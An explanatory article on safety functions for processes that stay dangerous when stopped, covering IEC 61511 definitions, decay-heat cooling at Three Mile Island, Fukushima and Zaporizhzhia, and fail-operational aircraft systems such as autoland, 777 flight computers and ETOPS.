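# Safety functions for processes with no passive safe state

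## What a safe state is, and when stopping does not reach one

A safety function is an action or continuing service that brings a machine or industrial process to a safe state or keeps it there. Most safety functions are stops. Pressing the red button on an escalator, for example, halts the steps and ends the danger from their movement. But a tank of chemicals that give off heat as they react needs cooling for as long as the reaction runs. If the cooling pump stops, the contents warm up, react faster and give off even more heat, and the tank can explode. A nuclear reactor that stays hot after shutdown, an aircraft in flight and an AI agent halfway through a payment are more like the tank than the escalator, because stopping may not make them safe.

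*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt machines, treats the escalator as the simplest case because anyone can see the hazard, nobody needs permission to press the stop button, and pressing it is generally safe. Even this stop can fail, because people may not press the button when they should. At Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. An employee eventually stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. People may also press the button without cause, and the sudden halt can injure riders. Both failures happen before the escalator is at rest. Once stopped, it is in a passive safe state, which lasts without power, control or supervision. The tank under cooling is in an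 actively held safe state, which lasts only while something keeps working.

### The basic terms

The core definitions for the process industries, which include chemicals, oil and gas, and paper, come from IEC 61511, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). India adopted Part 1 of the 2003 edition unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009). It defines a safety function as one intended to "achieve or maintain a safe state" against one particular hazardous event. Because the definition includes "maintain", a cooling pump can count as a safety function alongside a stop valve. The restriction to one event makes each function specific. The guidance in Part 2, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), gives the example of preventing the pressure in one particular vessel from exceeding 100 bar. An instrument system might do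 that by closing one particular valve within five seconds of the pressure reaching the limit.

The 2003 definition of a safe state is "state of the process when safety is achieved". Two neighbouring entries define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A safe state is therefore a state of the process in which the risk from the specified hazard is acceptable, though some risk may remain. Because the definition refers to the process and not to the equipment that guards it, a controller that shuts itself down correctly has not achieved a safe state if the tank it was cooling is heading for an explosion. Under the guidance, designers write the safe state down as a list of flows to start or stop, valves to open or close, and what each pump, compressor and agitator should be doing, so a safe state can include a running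 pump.

How quickly a safety function has to work depends on the process safety time. The 2003 definitions have no entry for it. IEC (2016), in the second edition of the standard, defined it as the time between a failure in the process or its ordinary control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does nothing. It is a property of the process alone. The function has to fit inside it:

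time to detect the failure + time to act + time for the process to respond < process safety time

Suppose a vessel would burst 90 seconds after its cooling fails. If the sensor takes 20 seconds to register the rise in temperature, the logic and the valve take 10, and the reaction takes another 40 to die down once the valve has cut off the feed, 20 seconds remain. For a service that must run without a break, the process safety time also sets an upper limit on how long an interruption can last.

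"Fail-safe" and "fail-operational" describe what a design does when part of it breaks. A Los Alamos National Laboratory engineering standard on instrument loops defines a system as fail-safe if it "will attain a safe state and remain safe" when it loses its activation energy, typically electricity or compressed air. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' process safety glossary defines a weaker term, *fail safe shutdown*, which requires only that the controller's outputs take up a predefined state within a set delay after a voltage drop or an internal failure. That state may not be safe for the process. For the cooled tank, "all outputs off" would be the wrong choice. A fail-operational design continues to perform its function after a specified fault. The 2003 definitions do not include "fail-operational", and their nearest term is fault tolerance, the ability to continue a required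 function in the presence of faults or errors.

### The note to the definition

The definition of a safe state is one line, but its note goes well beyond it and contains most of the definition's implications for processes like the tank.

To get from a potentially hazardous condition to the final safe state, a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states. Each of these must itself be safe, if only for a while, and their order can matter. The 2003 text requires designers to specify any states that are safe individually but create a new hazard when they occur together, such as several vessels releasing their pressure into one flare, the burner that disposes of waste gas.

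According to the second sentence, in certain cases a safe state "exists only so long as the process is continuously controlled". This is the actively held safe state, and it ceases to exist if control ends.

According to the last sentence, such control may be needed for a short or an indefinite period. A designer can cover a short period with a store, such as a battery or a tank of water, if somebody has worked out how long the need lasts. No store can cover an indefinite period, so the supply itself has to survive faults, or people have to repair and refill it while it runs.

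The 2016 edition keeps the definition and both sentences on continuous control word for word, but moves those two sentences into their own note. IEC added that some states are safer than others, and that a process may also pass through intermediate safe states on its way from normal operation to a hazardous condition. It also added a third note, that a state which is safe with regard to one safety function may make a hazardous event more likely with regard to another. These additions were not entirely new, since IADC's *Safe State*, an entry in the lexicon of the International Association of Drilling Contractors, reproduces nearly identical notes from a technical report that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2013. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), a consolidated version of the second edition, does not include the rewording in its list of significant technical changes.

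### Four cases

The note and the ordinary stop together give four cases, which differ in how a process reaches a safe state and in what keeps it there.

In the first case, loss of power alone makes the process safe and keeps it safe. For example, when an escalator loses power, its motor stops driving the steps, a brake holds them, and nothing further has to happen.

The second is a safe state that the plant reaches through a sequence of steps rather than a single abrupt stop. In the plant with several pressurised vessels and one flare, opening every relief valve at once would overload the flare, so the control system empties the vessels one after another. The plant passes through staged safe states, and once the last vessel is empty it stays safe, as a stopped escalator does. The 2003 standard normally calls for a manual emergency button that works independently of the safety system's logic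 unit, but the guidance permits wiring the button through that unit when the shutdown needs a sequence. The person pressing it then relies on the same electronics as the automatic system.

A batch reactor is an example of the third case, in which safety must be actively maintained for a limited time. Closing the feed does not remove what is already in the tank, so cooling must continue until the reaction has used up enough of its ingredients that the rest can no longer overheat. The operators can then turn everything off. The designer's main question is whether the cooling will last until that point.

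Some processes have no such end point. Certain organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to make plastics, decompose violently if they get warm, so a warehouse must refrigerate them for as long as it stores them. This fourth case requires active protection with no time limit. The owner can end the hazard by using up or destroying the stock, but not by waiting, because the peroxide is as dangerous after a month in the cold as on the first day.

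Engineers can sometimes redesign a process so that it has a passive safe state. A warehouse may need no refrigeration if it holds only a small amount of peroxide, spread out so that it sheds heat faster than it produces it. The IEC advises at the start of both editions of its standard that an inherently safe process design is, in most situations, the best way to achieve safety.

### What loss of power can and cannot do

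Functional safety standards also sort safety functions by how their own failure leads to harm. A demand mode function acts only when something else goes wrong. If it has failed unnoticed, harm still requires a second failure, in the process or its ordinary control system. A continuous mode function helps keep the process safe at all times, so its dangerous failure creates the hazard without a second failure, unless someone acts in time. In IEC's description, a demand mode function transfers the process into a safe state, while a continuous mode function "retains the process in a safe state as part of normal operation". The standard therefore grades the first kind mainly by its probability of failing when called on and the second by its dangerous failures per hour.

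The refrigeration of the peroxide store is a continuous mode function if nothing else would prevent a fire after the compressor fails. Emergency cooling for a batch reactor does not fit neatly into either demand mode or continuous mode. It starts only on demand, as a stop valve acts only on demand, but it must then keep running. A pump that starts but fails an hour later may leave the operators no better off than one that never started.

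Engineers can design an escalator or a fuel valve so that losing power triggers the safety function. An electric current holds the valve open against a spring. To trip the system (trigger the protective action), the logic cuts the current, and the spring closes the valve. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a power station failure has the same effect. This arrangement is called de-energize-to-trip, and its great advantage is that the most common faults stop the process, which reveals them.

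A cooling pump cannot work this way because a spring can store enough energy to shut a valve but not to move water for hours. Losing power therefore stops the cooling that the process depends on. The closest substitute is a valve that springs open when power is lost and lets water run down from a raised tank. That can be enough in the third case, if the tank holds more water than the reaction will need, but in the fourth case the tank eventually runs dry.

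Where safety needs power, the protective circuit is often energize-to-trip, meaning that it carries no current in normal operation and applying power triggers the action. A cut cable then disables the function without anyone noticing, so the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition discusses separate wiring for such circuits and fire protection for their cable trays. For any part that does not fail to the safe state when it loses power, the 2003 standard requires the system to detect a break in the circuit, detect the loss of power, and have a supplementary supply such as a battery. The guidance also suggests considering a local manual means of reaching the safe state. These measures make loss of power rarer or easier to notice, but losing power can still keep the process from reaching a safe state.

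### The railway air brake and the habit of stopping

The railway air brake is the classic example of a machine in which a fault has the same result as a command to stop. George Westinghouse's first version, of 1869, applied the brakes by sending compressed air from the locomotive down a pipe to each carriage, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. In his automatic brake of 1872, the locomotive keeps the pipe under pressure, which charges a small air reservoir on every carriage and holds the brakes off. When the pressure falls, a valve on each carriage lets air from the reservoir push the brakes on. The driver brakes by letting some air out of the pipe. A burst hose also lets air out and so applies the brakes, and if the train breaks in two, both halves brake. In 1893, as Perez recounts, the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which act along the train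 under the engine driver's control.

Even this model has two limits. The reservoirs leak, so air alone will not hold a parked train's brakes indefinitely, and crews secure the train with hand brakes. A stationary train is also safe only against the hazards of its own motion. It may be standing in the path of the next train, so signals have to hold that train back. The third note of 2016 covers this situation, in which one function's safe state raises the risk that another function has to control.

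This became the usual pattern for practical reasons. A designer who makes loss of energy the trigger does not have to foresee every fault, because many faults end in loss of energy. Most machines are dangerous because of the energy or material fed into them, so cutting the feed removes the danger. A false alarm causes a delay or some lost production, and owners can estimate that cost and usually accept it. All of this is true of brakes, presses and fuel burners, and there were far more of those to protect than processes like the peroxide store.

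IEC 61511 follows the same pattern. Its example of a watchdog, a device that checks whether a controller is still working, de-energizes the outputs to put the process into a safe state. According to the guidance, the minimum redundancy for sensors and valves assumes that they mostly fail towards the safe state or that the system detects dangerous failures. The standard covers continuous mode functions in much less detail. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes the systems that perform them as rare in the process industries and leaves engineers to design each one "on an individual basis", with further analysis where the general requirements may not be enough.

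## Nuclear reactors: cooling after shutdown, from the 1940s

A nuclear reactor has a shutdown mechanism that works much like the railway air brake. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current is cut, whether deliberately or by a power failure, the rods drop into the core within a few seconds. They absorb the neutrons that carry the chain reaction from one uranium nucleus to the next, and fission almost stops. Engineers call this a trip, or scram. The core still gives off heat, which must be removed to keep the fuel from melting.

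### The heat that remains

Each fission splits a nucleus into two smaller ones, most of them unstable. About six beta decays follow every fission, and each releases energy, according to *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020). Control rods prevent further fissions but don't stop these decays. The decay heat starts at 6 to 7% of the reactor's power. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) gives this as 180 to 210 megawatts (MW) for a reactor producing 3,000 MW of heat. For roughly the first 200 seconds, leftover fission adds a little more heat, according to *Improving Fission-product Decay Data for Reactor Applications* (2022).

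The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner made the first estimate of decay heat in the 1940s. The approximation that carries their names is:

P/P0 = 0.0622 [t^-0.2 − (t + T)^-0.2]

Here P is the heat output t seconds after the trip, P0 is the output before it, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had run at that power. The formula is based on the observation that the products of a fission release about 2.5 million electronvolts (MeV) per second one second after it, and that this rate then falls roughly as the −1.2 power of the time since the fission. Adding up the fissions over the operating period changes the exponent to −0.2 and brings in a factor of 5. A fission releases about 200 MeV in all, so the constant is 5 × 2.5/200, or about 0.062. The second term in the bracket accounts for the limited time the reactor had run.

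The formula gives these values for a 3,000 MW core after a year at full power. The last column assumes water already at its boiling point and atmospheric pressure.

| Time after trip | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 181 MW | 288 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 48 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 21 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 3.9 MW | 6 tonnes |
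| 1 year | 0.025% | 0.8 MW | 1.2 tonnes |

Boiling a kilogram of water takes 2.26 megajoules, so 13.3 MW boils away 5.9 kilograms a second, or 21 tonnes an hour. One fire hose can supply roughly that flow, but it is difficult to get the water into the core against whatever pressure is there, and to keep doing so for days without a long break.

These figures are approximate. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* notes that the formula does not seem to appear in either of the Way and Wigner papers that a handbook cites for it. It says such formulas can be expected to overstate the heat, by up to a factor of two, and are useful mainly for the first few days. Engineers today usually add up the contributions of the individual fission products by computer. The simple formula still correctly shows that the heat drops steeply in the first hour and very slowly after that, falling only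 from 0.44% to 0.32% between the first day and the third.

Decay heat does not depend on temperature, so it does not increase when cooling is lost, unlike the heat from a runaway chemical reaction. But above about 1,200°C, the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel react rapidly with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. According to the European Nuclear Society, if both normal and emergency cooling fail, the fuel and its supports can collapse into the bottom of the reactor vessel and melt through it.

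### From trip to cold shutdown

After the trip, operators take the reactor through a series of safe states. In a pressurised water reactor, the coolant is still at about 290°C and 155 bar. Under American licences, the reactor is in hot standby until the coolant cools to 177°C, in hot shutdown between 177°C and 93°C, and in cold shutdown below 93°C. When a fault requires a plant to shut down, its licence commonly allows about 36 hours to reach cold shutdown.

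While the reactor is hot, heat leaves through the steam generators, where the reactor's coolant boils a separate supply of water. The steam goes to a condenser or straight into the air. Operators have to keep the core covered, keep the coolant under enough pressure to stay liquid, and keep feeding water to the steam generators. Many plants have a feed pump that runs on this steam. It can work without mains power as long as its tank holds water and batteries power the controls and instruments.

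As the coolant cools, it makes too little steam for this to work well. The operators then start the residual heat removal system, whose electric pumps send the coolant through heat exchangers. Other pumps carry the heat to a river, a pond or the sea, which engineers call the ultimate heat sink. Colder, denser water also slows neutrons more effectively, so the control rods alone may not prevent the chain reaction from restarting. Operators therefore dissolve more boron in the coolant to absorb neutrons.

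In cold shutdown the coolant is below boiling point and needs no high pressure, so a leak is less violent and leaves more time for repairs. But cold shutdown depends on electric pumps at every stage of moving heat from the core to the river, whereas a hot reactor makes steam that can drive a pump. Operators who expect to lose electricity therefore have some reason to delay cold shutdown.

### Grid, diesels and batteries

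A tripped reactor no longer generates electricity, so the plant draws the power it needs from the grid. US rules require two physically independent circuits from the grid to the site. If both fail, emergency diesel generators start automatically, typically reach full speed in about ten seconds, and then power the essential pumps one after another. Until the generators take over, batteries run instruments, controls and some valves. The batteries can do this for a few hours, but they are far too small to drive the main cooling pumps.

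The diesels thus have to start and keep running, and published failure rates separate the two. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide et al., 2007), compiled for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from American operating experience, reports that diesels failed to start in about 0.5% of attempts and failed in the first hour under load in about 0.3%. After that, the failure rate was about 0.08% per hour. For a 24-hour run, these add up to a little under 3%. The hours after the first account for more than two-thirds of that, so tests that stop a diesel after an hour check only the smaller part of the risk.

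A second generator cuts the risk sharply only if the two do not share a weakness, such as contaminated fuel or a room that floods. In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule on station blackout, the loss of both grid and emergency alternating current. Operators had to show that each plant could cope with a blackout for a set period, usually four or eight hours. The accompanying guidance set reliability targets for the diesel generators of 95% or 97.5% per demand. The NRC accepted that a blackout could happen, but in setting these periods it assumed that somebody would restore power the same day.

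### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened while the plant had electrical power. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission under John Kemeny, describes the sequence. Just after four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps feeding the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped the reactor tripped as designed. The relief valve should have closed about five seconds later, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

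A light in the control room went out when the electrical signal holding the valve open ended. The light did not show the valve's actual position, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency injection pumps started at about two minutes and began to replace the lost water. Steam forming in the system pushed up the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls reactor pressure, and the operators concluded that the reactor was too full. They had been strongly warned in training against letting that tank fill completely. Within about five minutes of the start, they had shut off one injection pump and throttled the other.

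The main coolant pumps began to vibrate as steam mixed with the water. The operators stopped two of them after 73 minutes and the other two after 100 minutes, expecting the water to keep circulating on its own, but steam in the pipes blocked it. By then the reactor had lost about 32,000 gallons (120 cubic metres) of coolant, more than a third of the total, and the core was still producing over 20 MW. Nobody closed a second valve behind the stuck one until 2 hours 22 minutes into the accident. Forced circulation resumed nearly sixteen hours after the trip, and later examination found that about half the core had melted.

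The commission judged that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency injection running. So the automatic system was keeping the reactor in a safe state until operators who had misread that state switched it off. An indicator that shows the command instead of the result may do little harm on a stop valve, since operators can usually tell from the process whether it has stopped. But at Three Mile Island, cooling had to continue for hours, and the operators had no direct reading of the water level over the core.

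### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

An earthquake struck Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi tripped, the site lost its grid connections, and the diesels started. The plant worked as designed for about fifty minutes. The official Japanese investigations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), agree that a tsunami some 14 metres high then flooded the site from about 15:36, including most of the diesels, the switchgear that distributed their power, and the seawater pumps that connected the plant to its heat sink. Only one of the 13 emergency diesels, an air-cooled machine at Unit 6, kept supplying power, which saved Units 5 and 6, both already shut down.

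The three tripped reactors melted in the order in which their last cooling gave out.

Unit 1 had isolation condensers, tanks of water above the reactor in which steam condenses and drains back without a pump. The operators had been switching them off and on to avoid cooling the vessel too quickly, and the condensers were off when the tsunami hit. The flood then cut the battery supply. According to the government's investigation committee, the circuit for detecting a broken condenser pipe treated its own loss of power as a break and signalled the valves to close. This de-energize-to-trip logic protects against a leak, but here it acted to shut off cooling that the core needed. The control room had lost its valve indicators, and the staff believed for hours that the condensers were working. The plant's owner, TEPCO, estimated that core damage began about four hours after the earthquake.

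Unit 3 kept some battery power, and its steam-driven pumps supplied water until 02:42 on 13 March. The operators then stopped the last of these pumps, fearing that it would break, and could not lower the reactor pressure enough for a fire pump to take over. Fire engines began injecting water at 09:25, nearly seven hours later and too late to save the fuel. At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump ran for almost 70 hours without control power, far longer than it was designed to, and failed on 14 March. Hydrogen from the damaged cores blew apart the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4.

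The tsunami caused a common-cause failure. More diesels of the same kind in the same basements would have changed little, but one generator with a different cooling system, placed higher up, saved two reactors. In March 2012 the NRC responded by ordering American plants to prepare to handle an indefinite loss of power in three phases, first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally with equipment from elsewhere. The equipment for each phase has to last only until the next phase can take over. The industry set up two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to supply the last phase.

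### Passive cooling and its limits

Another approach is to make cooling after shutdown depend on fewer systems. Westinghouse's AP1000, which the NRC certified in 2006 and in amended form in 2011, can cool its core for 72 hours without pumps, diesel generators or operator action. Plants of this design have run in China since 2018 and in the US state of Georgia since 2023.

If all alternating current fails, valves open automatically and let hot coolant rise from the reactor into a heat exchanger inside a large tank of water. The coolant cools there, becomes denser and sinks back to the core, in a loop called natural circulation. The water in the tank eventually boils. Its steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel around the reactor, and gutters return the water to the tank. Water from another tank on the roof runs down the outside of the vessel, while rising air carries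 the heat away. Batteries power the monitoring and the valves that need a signal.

The 72 hours end when the roof tank runs low. The core is then still giving off about 0.32% of its full power, or 11 MW for a reactor of 3,400 MW, which is enough to evaporate about 15 tonnes of cold water an hour. Small auxiliary diesels and pumps can top up the tank from another one on site until about the seventh day. After that, someone has to bring in water or restore power. The state is therefore passive for three days in the most important sense, that it needs no outside supply, but over a longer period it is a held state with a large store.

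The main objection is that natural circulation is weak. If the water in one leg of a loop is 100 kilograms per cubic metre denser than in the other over a height of ten metres, the resulting pressure is about 0.1 bar, against six bar or more from a main coolant pump. A pocket of gas, a partly closed valve or a little extra friction can therefore greatly reduce the flow. An IAEA technical document, *Natural Circulation in Water Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2005), lists low driving force and unstable flow among the drawbacks. Three Mile Island showed the problem of low driving force in a full-size reactor. Unit 1 at Fukushima showed that a passive cooler can also depend on valves and on somebody knowing whether they are open.

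Small errors in the physics also matter more in passive cooling systems. After the AP1000 was certified, engineers found that less condensed water would return to the inner tank than the safety analysis had assumed, because some of it dripped off or ran elsewhere. Westinghouse redesigned the gutters, and the NRC reviewed the change while licensing a proposed plant in Levy County, Florida. NuScale's small reactor sits in a pool and, according to its maker, needs no added water or power for an unlimited time. In 2020 the NRC's advisory committee pointed out that boiling leaves boron behind, so nearly boron-free condensate could collect and restart the chain reaction if it entered the core. NuScale changed the design, and the NRC certified it in 2023.

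None of this makes passive cooling worse than pumps and diesels, which can also fail. Westinghouse calculated about one core-damage accident in two million reactor-years for the AP1000. That estimate depends on how well the company's models represent weak flows, which nobody can test in a full-size plant for every accident. But not needing diesels for the first three days is an improvement, and if the valves had opened, it would have helped at Fukushima.

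### Zaporizhzhia, 2025 and 2026

The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces seized in March 2022, has had to rely on its diesel generators while shut down. Its six reactors stopped generating electricity that September, and all are now in cold shutdown. By August 2026, only one outside power line supplied the site. The plant raised the water levels in its six spent fuel pools as a precaution against a long loss of power and diesel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*.

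Most outages have been short. The IAEA's *Update 300* (2025) describes one in July 2025 that left the plant on diesel generators for more than three and a half hours. A much longer one began that September and lasted a month. UN News (2025) reported during that outage that the agency considered the danger lower than at an operating plant, but that fuel could still melt in a complete blackout if power did not return in time. The IAEA reported that both remaining lines failed together for over two hours in December 2025.

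The losses then came faster. The IAEA's *Update 348* counted the outage of 26 April 2026, which lasted about an hour, as the fifteenth in over four years of war. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) counts the outage of 25 November as the twenty-eighth. Published counts differ slightly. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Nuclear safety critical at Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant after two-week blackout* (2026) counts the August outage as the twenty-seventh, and The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026) reports another on 8 November. On any of these counts, there were almost as many losses in seven months as in the previous four years.

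The outage that began on 20 August 2026 came closest to exhausting the diesel supply. Military activity had postponed a fuel delivery planned for May. On 1 September, World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) reported the IAEA's warning that, without grid power or more fuel, a station blackout could follow within about ten days. Katola's *Russia burns occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's last-resort generators as everyday power* (2026) reported that several dozen tonnes of diesel were trucked in from nearby stores and that the plant cut the number of running generators to two to save fuel. Ukrainian technicians repaired the line during a local ceasefire arranged by the IAEA, and power returned after 18 days, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

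At the American failure rate of about 0.08% per hour, a single diesel would have roughly a 30% chance of breaking down during 18 days of running. The rate may not fit these machines, but it shows why, in a long outage, spares and maintenance matter more than a reliable start. Zaporizhzhia has plenty of spares, with 19 generators by the November count. But they all burn diesel, and shelling of the access roads can stop fuel deliveries to the whole plant.

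When the line failed again on 25 November, four generators started and the staff soon shut down two. They also switched off every reactor heat removal pump, leaving only the cooling pumps of two spent fuel pools running. Coolant temperatures rose slowly, and the operators planned to restart pumps from time to time. After four years of decay, the reactors produced little heat. The Way–Wigner formula, used here well beyond its reliable range, gives about 200 kilowatts for a 3,000 MW core that had run for a year, and somewhat more after a longer run. That would warm 300 tonnes of water by about half a degree an hour, so the operators could save diesel by interrupting cooling, which would have been dangerous in 2022. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days in this configuration. New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026) reported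 that grid power returned on the evening of 5 December, the eleventh day, after another local truce.

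## Aircraft: keeping control after a fault, since the 1960s

The staff at Zaporizhzhia could switch off cooling pumps in 2026 because the reactors had already cooled for four years, but an aircraft in flight does not become safer with time. Its wings produce lift only while air flows over them, so it has to keep moving, and something has to keep steering it. If the engines stop, an airliner can glide about 17 kilometres for every kilometre of height it loses. A glide from cruising altitude lasts somewhat under half an hour, and the controls have to work throughout. Some light aircraft carry a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft, but airliners do not, so they can reach a passive safe state only by landing.

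### Automatic landing

British airlines had reason to automate landing because winter fog regularly closed London's airports. On 10 June 1965, a Hawker Siddeley Trident arriving at Heathrow from Paris made what Airways' *6/10/1965* describes as the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight.

Until then, an autopilot with a fault could simply disconnect, because at cruising altitude the pilot has time to take over. But thirty metres above a runway in fog, the aircraft is about eight seconds from the ground and the pilot may see nothing outside. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1971) therefore distinguished two kinds of system. After a fault, a fail-passive system gives a warning and leaves the aircraft in trim, without driving any control surface to its limit. The pilot then lands by hand or climbs away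 for another attempt. A fail-operational system has enough redundancy to complete the landing.

The number of channels largely determines which kind a designer gets. If two channels disagree, the comparison can't show which one is wrong, so both have to disconnect. With three channels, two that agree can outvote the third and keep operating. The Trident used three channels. Its rival, the Vickers VC10, used two autopilots, each with its own monitor, which was at first expected to be cheaper and lighter. The FAA accepted both arrangements, as well as a single fail-passive autopilot backed by an independent display that the pilot could follow to fly by hand to the runway.

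*CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's landing rules, requires a fail-operational system to work as a fail-passive one after a first failure that removes its redundancy. A fail-passive system may lose automatic control in the last part of the approach at most once in a thousand approaches. Total loss of a fail-operational system must be "extremely remote", which in aviation rules means no more than about once every ten million flight hours.

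The 1971 guidance also defined an alert height, then at most 100 feet (30 metres). If part of the redundant system fails above that height, the crew abandons the approach. If it fails lower down, they continue with the equipment that still works, because a few more seconds on a reduced system carry less risk than starting a climb almost at ground level. The FAA's current guidance, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, requires the system to announce a drop from fail-operational to fail-passive above the alert height and to suppress that message below it. Below the alert height, the pilots could do nothing useful with the message, and it might lead them to disconnect a system that still works.

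### One in a billion

Regulators want each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft, to occur on average less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. The official guidance derives this limit from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or 10^-7 per hour. The regulators made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the 10^-7 equally among them. A separate rule forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

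A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would encounter one such condition about every 33 years. If all hundred were exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have three catastrophes a year, so the target keeps catastrophes rare only when most conditions are well below it.

Nobody can confirm a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour by testing. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10^-9, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340 years on a thousand test rigs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such reliability for software. Building several versions does not avoid the problem, they found, because experiments cannot show that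 the versions fail independently. Engineers instead calculate the rate for hardware from component failure rates, with an allowance for causes that make several components fail together, and regulators judge software by how rigorously its makers developed and checked it.

### How the Boeing 777 outvotes a faulty computer

The Boeing 777, in service since 1995, flies through three primary flight computers. Each contains three lanes, which are complete computers built around processors from different manufacturers. The Boeing engineer Ying Chin Yeh described the arrangement in *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (1996). It works roughly like this:

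1. In each computer, one lane is in command. It calculates a position for every control surface and sends its proposal to the other two computers.
2. Each commanding lane now has three proposals and selects the middle one. If the proposals for the elevator are 2.0, 2.1 and 25 degrees, it selects 2.1. An average would have been 9.7, enough to pitch the aircraft violently.
3. The computers send the selected value to four electronic units that drive the control surfaces.
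4. The other lanes in each computer compare the commanding lane's output with their own. If the difference stays above a limit for a set time, they cut that lane off and another takes command.
5. A computer that can no longer check itself disconnects, and the remaining computers continue.

Selecting the middle value stops a wrong command from reaching the elevator before any lane has located the fault. The monitors can therefore check for longer before rejecting a lane, which makes them less likely to reject a healthy one. If all three computers are unavailable, the four units pass the pilots' inputs directly to the control surfaces.

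The limit in the fourth step is hard to set. *Method and apparatus for implementing a databus voter* (Jackson, 1996), a Boeing patent, describes three flight computers that run on separate clocks. Such computers read the sensors at slightly different moments, so their answers differ a little even when nothing is wrong. The limit must be loose enough to avoid shutting down good channels but tight enough to catch errors. Space Shuttle engineers began with the same simple plan of discarding outliers and taking the middle value, but NASA recalls that the process proved "extremely complex and troublesome".

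Keeping track of failed parts can itself go wrong, as it did on a 777 near Perth in August 2005. Australian investigators found that an acceleration sensor had broken in 2001 and that the aircraft's inertial unit had excluded it. When another sensor failed four years later, a software error let the unit use the broken one again. The aircraft pitched up and climbed about 3,000 feet while losing speed. The crew recovered and returned to Perth.

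### Airbus control laws as degraded modes

Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire to airliners with the A320 in 1988. Its pilots move a sidestick, and computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces. Each of the main computers has a command channel and a monitoring channel. If the outputs of the two channels disagree, the computer disconnects and another takes over. As computers or sensors fail, the aircraft switches to simpler rules for interpreting the stick, which Airbus calls control laws.

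| Law | Effect of moving the stick | Automatic limits | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a change in flight path or a rate of roll | Stall, overspeed, bank angle and structural load | No fault, or one that leaves enough redundancy |
| Alternate | Much the same in pitch, more direct in roll | Structural load; most others lost or reduced | Several computers lost, or speed readings that disagree |
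| Direct | Moves the surfaces in proportion to the stick | None | Further losses |
| Mechanical backup | None; the pilots use the trim wheel and rudder pedals | None | Temporary loss of all electrical control |

These are degraded modes in the strict sense, since the aircraft continues to fly with less help. The system is designed to remove a limit when its data may be wrong, because stall protection acting on a false reading could push the nose down in normal flight. But the pilots then lose that protection while they are also dealing with a fault. The mechanical backup is meant only to hold the aircraft steady while the crew restores a computer.

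### Diversion with a time limit

An airliner over the ocean also needs to be able to reach an airport after a fault. In 1953, US regulators required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. In 1985 the FAA began to approve 120 minutes for aircraft and airlines that met extra conditions, and in 1988 it allowed 180. Some 777s have had a limit of 330 minutes since 2011, and European regulators approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 in 2014.

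These rules, known as ETOPS, divide a diversion into a series of safe states. After an engine failure, the aircraft descends to an altitude it can hold on the other engine, flies to the chosen airport and lands. Each stage depends on a supply that must outlast it. For instance, the fire suppression in the cargo hold must last at least 15 minutes longer than the longest permitted diversion.

For 180-minute approval, the benchmark is about 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. If failures are independent, the chance of losing the remaining engine during a three-hour diversion is then 3 × 0.00002, or about one in 17,000. The rules therefore also address shared causes of failure, for example by restricting the same mechanic from doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

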